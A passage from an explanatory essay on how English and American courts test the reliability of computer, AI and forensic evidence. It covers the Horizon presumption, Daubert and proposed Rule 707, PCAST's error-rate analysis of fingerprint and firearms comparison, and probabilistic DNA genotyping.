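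Lawal and colleagues, from the PROBabLE Futures research project, would shift the burden to the prosecution and its expert witnesses, with scrutiny that varies across their three tiers. Their proposed definition would cover information produced by software or an automated algorithm, "rather than by direct human perception or input", that a party wants to use as evidence of a fact. This would include the balance Horizon calculated, even though a clerk had typed in each sale.

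Tiers would save time in breath-test cases, but a system's complexity is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Horizon added and subtracted sums of money across a network and did not estimate probabilities, so a court that sorted systems by their apparent sophistication could easily have put it in too low a tier. Lawal and colleagues reserve the lightest tier for regulated devices, so Horizon shouldn't qualify for it, but lawyers would argue about the boundary in the cases where the classification mattered.

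There is also a respectable argument for keeping the presumption. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and *Hamilton* was decided on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose. If the Post Office had obeyed the existing law, juries would have heard about the bugs and the presumption might have done little harm.

That is right about the cause of many of the convictions, but disclosure and the presumption are more closely connected than it suggests. A prosecutor who must prove that a system worked has a reason to ask its supplier about faults before trial, while one who can presume that it worked has no such reason and may sincerely regard a request for error logs as a fishing expedition. Staged disclosure seems the best of these options because it makes the party with access to the system produce the records without requiring a technical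 trial in every case. Like all disclosure, it still depends on that party being honest about which records exist.

### The attempt to change the law in 2026

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025 and included a question about what made the presumption hard to rebut. The Ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but in February 2026 members of the House of Lords were still asking about the outcome.

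In Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, available on Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69. During the debate, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, complained that the government had had nine months to produce an answer. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, blamed a lack of "bandwidth" and asked peers to leave it with her. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that later that month another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

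Chakrabarti returned in March with Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption but kept a quick way to admit routine evidence. Computer evidence could be admitted if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to contest reliability. This would handle the breath-test problem better than restoring section 69, since most printouts would be admitted unopposed. The second condition is the weak point, because a judge who thought of Horizon as a tried and tested system might have decided that no reasonable challenge was possible, leaving the accused in the same position as Misra.

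Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, drew on a letter from Levitt about other countries. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison weakens the prediction of paralysis, but authenticating a printout would not by itself expose a bug in the system that produced it.

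Arbuthnot believed after meeting Levitt that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt but said that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful review later. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, and the Bill became law.

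The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the judges and lawyers who write the rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved a narrower set of amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places the amendments in Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay, and describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility.

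Those conditions are in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records and requires, among other things, that the person who supplied the information could have had personal knowledge of it. Section 129 applies where a machine's statement depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. Arbuthnot had argued in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026) that computer evidence is hearsay, so the approach answers part of his complaint. Enforcing section 129 properly would make prosecutors show that staff had entered the right figures, but it would do much less to show whether the software then processed them correctly, as when Horizon turned one £8,000 transfer into four. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

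The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly came into force on 5 October and did not change Part 20. Even if the hearsay amendments follow, the committee's powers are limited. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records its view that procedure rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption also comes from the common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

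## The reliability test a judge applies before trial

The interpreters' voice-matching program may use a method that does not work, even if the recording is unaltered and the computer has no bugs. In American courts, a judge examines the method before the jury hears about it. The interpreters' panel has no such step, so suppose instead that prosecutors charge the candidate with fraud in an American court and want to use her score of 41 as evidence. Her lawyer would ask the judge to exclude it. The prosecution would disclose its expert's report, and the judge would often hold a hearing without the jury where both sides question the expert.

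### Frye and general acceptance

The older of the two American tests comes from *Frye v. United States*, a murder appeal that a federal court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1923. James Frye wanted the jury to hear from an expert who had given him a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court agreed because a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including Washington, New York and Illinois, still use a version of the *Frye* test.

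Under *Frye*, a judge finds out whether experts in the field accept a method and doesn't have to understand the science. This test may keep out a sound new method for years until experts accept it, and can let in a bad one that a whole profession has accepted. The choice of field can also determine the result. Engineers who build voice recognition for bank logins might accept the program that scored the candidate, while forensic phoneticians might not.

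### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children with birth defects sued the maker of a morning-sickness drug. Their experts had reanalysed published studies and concluded that the drug could cause such defects. The lower courts rejected this work because other scientists did not generally accept it. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and whether it fitted the facts of the case. The Court suggested five factors, which apply to the voice matcher as follows.

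- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? The developers could run the program on pairs of recordings whose speakers they already know.
- Have the developers published the method, and have other scientists reviewed it? A company that keeps its program secret may have little to show here. The Court did not make publication essential, since some good work is too new or too specialised to attract a journal.
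- What is the known or potential rate of error? The judge would want to know how often the program reports two speakers when there was only one.
- Do standards control how people use the technique? These might set a minimum length of recording, a maximum level of background noise, and who may change the threshold of 50.
- Do specialists generally accept the method? The whole of the *Frye* test survives as this one consideration.

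A judge may give these factors different weights or use others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned an expert on tyre failure, the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based testimony and stressed that the list was flexible. Appeal courts overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same program and both rulings could survive appeal.

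### Rule 702 after 2023

Federal judges now apply the test in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The witness must be qualified as an expert. The party offering the testimony must also show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

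The last requirement matters a great deal for software. A program that performs well on clear recordings meets the third requirement only for clear recordings. The prosecution would still have to show that it works on the voice of a hoarse candidate speaking into a cheap headset.

The words "more likely than not" were added to Rule 702 only in December 2023, although the Supreme Court had held in 1987 that this standard governs questions of admissibility. Furman explains that many courts had treated the rule's requirements as matters of weight. A judge who doubted an expert's data could let the expert testify and leave those doubts to the jury. Under the amended text, a judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that the voice matcher works on recordings like this one must exclude the score. The committee note to the amendment also warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when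 their method is subjective and open to error.

### State v. Puloka

In March 2024 a judge in King County, Washington, applied *Frye* to AI-enhanced video in a triple murder case. The defendant, Joshua Puloka, said he had fired in self-defence outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. A bystander's phone video of part of the incident was blurry, so the defence hired a filmmaker, who sharpened it with a commercial program called Topaz Video AI.

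The prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst, compared the two versions. The enhanced one had about sixteen times as many pixels. Since the phone had never captured that extra detail, the program must have estimated it. The analyst believed the program had added false detail and removed some real detail. The filmmaker was experienced in video production but had no forensic training. He did not know what footage the developers had used to train the program, or whether it relied on generative AI.

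Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video, but his ruling did not affect the original clip. He found that forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the method, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The program's popularity with film-makers did not change his decision, which seems right, because a picture that looks good to an editor may not show a jury what happened. The judge also objected that the program used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there, and he feared a long trial within a trial about how it worked.

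A judge applying *Daubert* would probably have reached the same result, since the defence could offer no forensic testing, error rate or operating standards. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned one program used by one witness. But it shows the test working as intended. The defence presented its filmmaker as an expert, so the prosecution could question him about the method and the judge could consider his lack of answers.

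### A result without an expert

Suppose the prosecutors in the interpreters' case read about *Puloka* and, instead of a phonetician, call the clerk who loaded the two recordings and clicked "compare". The clerk tells the jury what appeared on the screen and gives no opinion about the voices. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, which the clerk is not giving.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. Furman, using facial recognition as his example, says the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output through a certificate, or through a lay witness who "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. The prosecution could therefore avoid the hardest questions about its method by calling such a witness instead of an expert.

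At the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' meeting in May 2026, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, illustrated the problem using the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools extract data from phones. She accepted that a simple copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if investigators then feed the data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, she said, the output is an opinion and needs a different test. Roth, who also spoke, gave the example of software that works out which of a suspect's contacts are important. Under the present rules, Roth said, a judge could admit that conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

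A judge could also refuse to admit the clerk's evidence, because Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge. Some judges would treat the evidence as that kind of opinion, but the candidate cannot count on getting one of them.

### Why "produces an accurate result" does not close the gap

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Like other authentication rules, it sets a low threshold. A judge who doubted the voice matcher could still admit its score if a reasonable jury might find the matcher accurate, whereas under Rule 702 the judge's own doubts would be decisive.

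A proponent can also avoid the accuracy requirement by authenticating the item in some other way. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, found only nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. The proponent had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in just two of them. In ten of the other seventeen, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible anyway. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, a method of authentication that requires no proof that a device is accurate.

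The sample omits oral rulings and rulings missing from the commercial databases, so it cannot show how common the rule is in everyday practice. It is more useful for showing how judges reason when someone raises the rule, and their reasoning is inconsistent. In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit them wholesale because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. In *United States v. Gafford*, by contrast, a witness testified about tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag, and the court accepted the evidence although she was not familiar with the device's internal workings. *Gogic* was the only one of the nineteen cases to involve AI.

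The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks proof that a system works does not belong among methods of authenticating a particular document or image. Capra, the committee's reporter, agrees that the reliability requirement is in the wrong place, but he hesitated to recommend repeal because parties might need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales and blood-pressure monitors. None of the nineteen cases involved such a machine, and nearly all concerned computers, phones, GPS devices or similar electronics.

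### Rule 707, from the first text to the redraft

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to machine output offered without an expert witness. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee approved the proposal for publication in May 2025 by eight votes to one. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee settled on a substantially different draft for further study.

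| | Text published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | Products of artificial intelligence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave them |
| Reliability | The four requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | Essentially the same four, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in "exceptional circumstances" |
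| Notice | Not in the text | Reasonable notice to the other side, or the evidence is inadmissible |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

The exception in the redraft relies on judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute. Capra gave the example of a distance from Google Maps. Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, thought judicial notice was too subjective to reliably exempt established technologies. Roth expected uncertainty until judges agreed on which technologies qualified.

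Capra offered the committee three versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another also required an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine. That would in effect have merged Rule 707 into Rule 702. Members preferred the middle version in the table, partly because good validation studies might one day make an expert unnecessary. Roth noted that it requires the proponent to "provide" an expert and assumed that a sworn statement could be enough. In the interpreters' case, a phonetician might therefore satisfy the judge with a sworn statement and never appear before the jury.

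The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Voice matching and face recognition systems easily fit this definition. An accounting system that adds up sales and subtracts payments may not, so a case like Horizon could fall outside the rule. The published text was more likely to cover it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* identifies the same weakness for electronic evidence in general and concludes that Rule 901(b)(9), though misplaced, should stay for now as a backstop.

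### What judges would consider

Draft committee notes accompany proposed rules and guide judges without binding them. The note to the redraft, which Furman reproduces, lists matters that a judge would usually consider. These matters are more specific than the *Daubert* factors, and several would make the voice matcher's output harder to admit.

- Is the training data representative of the people in the case? The developers would have to say how many speakers with the candidate's accent it included.
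- Has anyone validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances? Tests on studio recordings prove little about an exam hall full of people talking at once.
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output? If the developer has since updated the program and discarded the old version, nobody can check whether it would produce 41 again.
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can they and the opposing party get access to it? The note mentions research licences as one route.
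- Has the opposing party received enough information about how and why the system works? This includes whatever a human expert would have had to disclose.

The note does not specify how many bad answers should lead a judge to exclude the evidence. It also leaves a problem with independent evaluation unresolved, because a police force that buys a program may be unable to make the vendor license it to researchers. A judge could still count the vendor's refusal against the prosecution, and if enough judges did so, buyers would have a reason to negotiate access before signing a contract. The note deals separately with systems that nobody can explain.

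If the judge admitted the output, the other side could attack it at trial with contrary data, its own expert or examples of inconsistent results. The note concedes that having no one to cross-examine remains "a concern". It suggests that judges tell jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Objections and replies

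Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was far too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said the term could cover household appliances and ordinary tools. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would have excluded emails and phone extractions without requiring anyone to define AI. The committee chose "artificial intelligence", and people now disagree about how to define it. Shapiro pointed out that the Justice Department uses a different definition and that many tools familiar to the courts may combine AI with other technology.

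A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to borrowing from Rule 702 at all. The witness argued that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms", and that the committee should write standards for machines directly. Capra replied that AI output would then face one set of requirements when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. His point is strong, because two sets of requirements would give lawyers a new reason to choose the easier route.

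The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Shapiro argued similarly for the Justice Department, which would prefer not to have the rule. She said judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. Roth's Cellebrite example is the best answer to this argument. Rule 611 lets a careful judge ask for an expert, but it gives the accused no right to one and sets no standard for the machine's output.

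Shapiro also argued that the rule was premature because the problem had yet to appear in court. Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Neither side has a count of such cases. Written opinions are a poor guide because most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and when a defendant pleads guilty after seeing a face match, there is no ruling on the match. Defenders see these cases even though they are missing from databases of opinions, which is a reason to give their account some weight.

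Some opponents feared the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, applauded the rule's goals in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers might infer from a rule on admitting AI output without an expert that they no longer need one. Roth answered in a letter to the committee that "the status quo already allows this". The redraft goes further to meet the objection by normally requiring an expert, and its note says the rule is not meant to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

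That does not fully answer a concern raised by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI output at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. Under the redraft, the candidate's lawyer might get answers from a phonetician's sworn statement before trial, then have only the clerk to question in front of the jury. Capra's third version would have prevented this, but it would have required a live expert even for systems with an excellent record.

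### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the committee unanimously agreed to take the redraft, along with draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, to a small conference of AI specialists and litigators at its October meeting in Boston. Members wanted advice on how to define AI and on how parties can prove that an AI system's conclusions are reliable. Officials may still shelve the project. Law360 attributes its troubles to worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

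The committee has agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment, so even if the project survives, it could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. It will do so only if defence lawyers challenge machine-generated evidence and judges write down their reasons. Until a new rule takes effect, the candidate's lawyer can raise every question in the draft note with a federal judge, but no rule specifically requires the prosecution to answer them when its only witness is the clerk.

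## Measuring how often the method is wrong

Judges who apply *Daubert* ask for a method's error rate, but nobody had measured one for many of the techniques that American courts had accepted for decades. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, found that much forensic evidence, including bitemark and firearms identifications, reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". The report blamed the system more than individual analysts. Laboratories followed different standards, and few researchers had studied how rare the compared features were.

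In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else scientists could do to improve forensic science. Its 2016 report in response, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, covers methods that compare two samples to decide whether they share a source, such as fingerprint, bullet and DNA comparison.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

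PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies show that examiners get the same result when they repeat a test, agree with one another, and are right often enough for the intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case can use the method reliably, did so, and claims no more than the studies support. The samples in those studies must also resemble the one in the case, so how well the voice matcher performs on a hoarse candidate with a cheap headset is a question of validity as applied. PCAST meant the two kinds of validity to correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702.

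Scientists can test a method step by step when it leaves little to human judgment, as with DNA analysis of a sample from one person. A fingerprint examiner, however, chooses which ridges to compare and decides how much similarity is enough, so nobody can inspect the individual steps. For such methods, PCAST asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners each judge pairs of samples and researchers who know which pairs share a source count the wrong answers. Researchers could test the voice matcher the same way without seeing its code.

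PCAST set conditions for a good study. The samples should be as poor as those in real cases and come from the relevant populations. Nobody in contact with the examiners should know the answers. The researchers should fix the design beforehand, have no stake in the outcome and share their data. A separate group should also get similar results.

The study should measure both the false positive rate and sensitivity, which is how often the method detects a true match. In most forensic comparisons, a false positive is a match between samples from different sources. The interpreters' body accuses people whose voices do not match, so for it a false positive is a report of "different speaker" for two recordings of the same person.

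Investigators cannot measure a method's error rates from real cases because they seldom learn the true answer. PCAST quotes a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the FBI's error rate was one in every 11 million cases. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That calculation counts every undiscovered mistake as a correct answer.

### What 300 clean trials prove

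Suppose the voice matcher's developers tested it on 300 pairs of recordings, each pair from a single speaker, and it never reported "different speaker". A program that occasionally makes this mistake could produce the same result by luck, so the test would not establish the error rate of zero that the developers might advertise.

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

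(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. A program that wrongly flags one honest candidate in 100 would still pass all 300 tests about one time in 20.

| Trials without a false positive | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
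| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the body examines 5,000 honest candidates a year, a 1% rate would mean about 50 false accusations. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developers made their 300 pairs from only 30 speakers, they learned less about how voices vary than they would have from 300 independent pairs, and the true limit could be well above 1%.

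PCAST recommends giving jurors the upper limit, because the true rate could reasonably be that high. The same approach works when a study does find errors, though the calculation is longer.

### The figures for fingerprints and firearms

By 2016, PCAST had found only two properly designed black-box studies of fingerprint comparison and one of firearms examination, in which examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. The last row of the table combines four older studies that had a weaker design.

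| Study | False positives among conclusive answers | Best estimate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms (2014) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Four closed-set studies, firearms | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |

In the FBI study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers made the test hard by searching a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The Miami-Dade researchers did not do this, yet their examiners made far more mistakes. The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of the 42 false positives were probably clerical errors. PCAST refused to exclude these after the fact, although it reported that doing so would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate to 1 in 73.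 Counting these errors seems right because a clerical error can also send an innocent person to prison, but they are weak evidence of whether examiners can tell fingerprints apart.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid but that its error rate was much higher than most jurors would expect. Mock jurors in one study had guessed that the rate was 1 in 5.5 million. Firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity because no second group had confirmed the result of the Ames Laboratory study. PCAST left judges to decide whether to admit firearms comparisons.

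The Ames study also shows that an average error rate can reveal little about one examiner. Five of the 218 participants made 20 of the 22 false identifications. A defendant therefore needs to know how the examiner in the case has performed on realistic tests, as well as how the profession performs overall.

### How a study can flatter a method

The Ames examiners compared 2,178 pairs from different guns and called 735 of them inconclusive. Including those answers in the total lowers the false positive rate from 1 in 66 to 1 in 99. PCAST leaves them out because an accused person usually faces a conclusive result. In PCAST's extreme example, a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. The method's makers could report an error rate of 1%, even though every conclusive answer was wrong.

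The treatment of inconclusive answers mattered more in a second firearms study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, published in 2023. It tested 173 examiners and reported false positive rates of about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. But examiners called about two thirds of the different-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive, so the rate for bullets among conclusive answers alone was about 2%. Examiners reasonably say that "inconclusive" is the correct answer when a bullet carries too few marks. But examiners who know they are being tested may also answer "inconclusive" on hard comparisons that they would decide in a real case.

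Easy test items also lower the measured error rate. In a closed-set study, examiners match bullets to a group of guns that always includes the right one, so they can score perfectly by picking the closest gun each time. In a real case, investigators may not have found the right gun. The head of the Defense Forensic Science Center, which helped fund the Ames study, compared similar tests to a Sudoku puzzle, in which early answers help with later ones. When one study left out the right gun for two of its 15 items, the false positive rate on those items was about 1 in 49, roughly 100 times the closed-set rate. The studies also used different guns and examiners, so the test design may not explain the whole difference.

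An easy test of the voice matcher would use two recordings made minutes apart on the same good microphone. The interpreters' body instead compares a registration recording with one made much later in a noisy hall.

Developers can report a misleadingly low error rate without being dishonest, because they choose the samples, know which settings suit their program and may never publish a disappointing test. PCAST thought it entirely appropriate for developers to test their own methods but wanted outsiders to test them too. It admired the FBI's fingerprint study but noted that the study lacked independent partners, and said that future studies should have them.

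### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 American chief prosecutors, wrote to President Obama that it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic. The Justice Department objected more specifically that a black-box study tests one examiner working alone, while many laboratories have a second examiner check each identification. It argued that the two examiners' error rates should be multiplied, which would change the Miami-Dade figure from 1 in 24 to 1 in 576.

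PCAST replied that two examiners may both misjudge the same difficult print. The second examiner also often knows what the first decided. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, with "100 percent certainty". Reviewers later blamed confirmation bias.

The Miami-Dade study provides some evidence for the department's view. Second examiners looked at 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none of them. But by the arithmetic above, zero repeats in 15 is consistent with a repeat rate of up to 18%, and the study did not report on the other 27. Checking probably removes many errors, but nobody had measured how many. Casework can also be less accurate than a study, because examiners may know that the police already suspect someone. PCAST suggested adding disguised test samples to ordinary casework, which would measure the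 combined effect of checking and of examiners' knowledge about suspects.

The department also asked PCAST to accept a new paper as a second firearms study. PCAST declined, because the paper covered only 31 examiners and most of its comparisons were between different makes of gun, which are easier to tell apart. Some forensic scientists worried that black-box studies would divert effort from replacing human judgment with objective measurement. Others feared that excluding bitemark evidence would make some defendants harder to convict. In the few bitemark studies PCAST found, false positive rates were typically above 10%, so some of the convictions prevented by excluding this evidence would have been unjustified.

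Later results support PCAST's view of fingerprints. In a study published in 2025, 156 examiners compared prints that a database search had returned as close matches. They wrongly matched about 0.2% of the pairs from different people, and one examiner made most of those errors. The second firearms study is not the independent confirmation PCAST had asked for, because the Ames Laboratory took part in both firearms studies. The second study's error rate is also open to dispute because of the disagreement over inconclusive answers.

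### From a DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

DNA from one person rarely causes much dispute. But a swab from a door handle may hold DNA from several people, and analysts used to interpret such mixtures largely by judgment. PCAST describes an experiment in which researchers gave 17 analysts the DNA results from a real rape case without background information. Only one agreed with the original experts, who had known that another suspect had accused the defendant. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate old DNA statistics. One statistic changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36 because the laboratory had changed its method of calculation.

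Probabilistic genotyping software was meant to make the interpretation of DNA evidence more consistent. Defendants have fought to see the source code of the two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele. In March 2025, STRmix's makers announced that 91 American laboratories were using it (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026).

1. **The laboratory measures the DNA.** It copies about 20 places in the DNA where people commonly differ. At each place, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. An instrument draws a peak for each allele it detects, and more DNA gives a higher peak. With very little DNA, a real allele may fail to appear. The copying process also creates small false peaks beside real ones.
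2. **The analyst estimates how many people contributed.** Seven different alleles at one place mean at least four people, since each has no more than two. This is only a minimum, because people who share alleles are hard to count.
3. **The program weighs the possible combinations.** It tries sets of profiles for that number of people and gives more weight to those that explain the peaks well. Simpler programs consider only which alleles are present, while others also use the height of the peaks.
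4. **The program compares the result with the suspect's profile.** The likelihood ratio is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person did instead.

A simplified example shows how the weights affect the answer. Suppose that only two profiles could explain one contributor's peaks at one place in the DNA. Profile A, which the suspect has, occurs in 5% of people, and profile B occurs in 2%. The program gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. The likelihood ratio at this place is then

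0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 16

A second program makes different assumptions about false peaks and gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9. Its ratio is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 4

Programs multiply the ratios from different places. If the same thing happened at ten places, the first program would report a combined ratio of about a trillion and the second about 2.4 million, even though both received the same peaks and neither has a coding error.

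PCAST mentions a murder case in Potsdam, New York, in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, led to different conclusions about whether the defendant's DNA was in a tiny sample from the victim's fingernail. In 2016 the judge excluded the DNA evidence against the defendant.

PCAST regarded programs that interpret DNA mixtures as a major improvement on human judgment. But it found that studies had established their reliability only for mixtures of up to three people and, for three-person mixtures, only when the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The published tests on four-person mixtures used only two to 17 samples per paper. In 2018 STRmix's developers and 31 laboratories responded with results from 2,825 known mixtures of three to six people. These results greatly extended the evidence, although the developers were again involved in producing it.

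### NIST's final review

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, spent several years reviewing this field. In a 2021 draft, it said there was "not enough publicly available data" for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Several laboratories replied that accreditation inspectors had already examined their validation studies, and invited NIST's team to look at the studies privately.

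Butler, Iyer and colleagues declined a private visit because, as they explain in the final version of *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), it would only replace "trust the laboratory" with trust in NIST's authors. But they found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need. They also noted that analysts' proficiency tests consist mainly of samples from one person and simple two-person mixtures, which are easier than much of their casework.

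In the final review, Butler and colleagues concluded that they could not give an overall verdict on the reliability of likelihood ratios, even with better data, partly because no sample has a single true ratio. If one program reports a ratio of a million for someone who did contribute to the sample and another reports a billion, there is no correct figure to check them against, whereas a fingerprint examiner who declares a match is either right or wrong.

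Testers can still check whether the ratios are well calibrated. If they are, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or higher. STRmix's developers say they have run more than nine billion comparisons with non-contributors. But a million comparisons against one mixture mostly test how the program handles that mixture, so the number of different mixtures matters more than the number of comparisons when the next case involves a new mixture.

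Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for identifying contributors to a DNA mixture. They say that tests on known samples of similar complexity must support its use in a case, and that general statements about reliability should not be applied to particular cases. They also warn that the likelihood ratio does not show how the DNA got there. A person's DNA can reach an object they never touched, for example through a handshake with someone who touches it later.

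### The validated range in court

Before a laboratory uses such a program in casework, it runs its own tests on known mixtures. Jin and colleagues, who studied how laboratories follow a standard for this work, explain that one aim is to find the validated range, meaning the conditions under which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. The most important conditions are the number of contributors, their shares of the DNA and the total amount of DNA.

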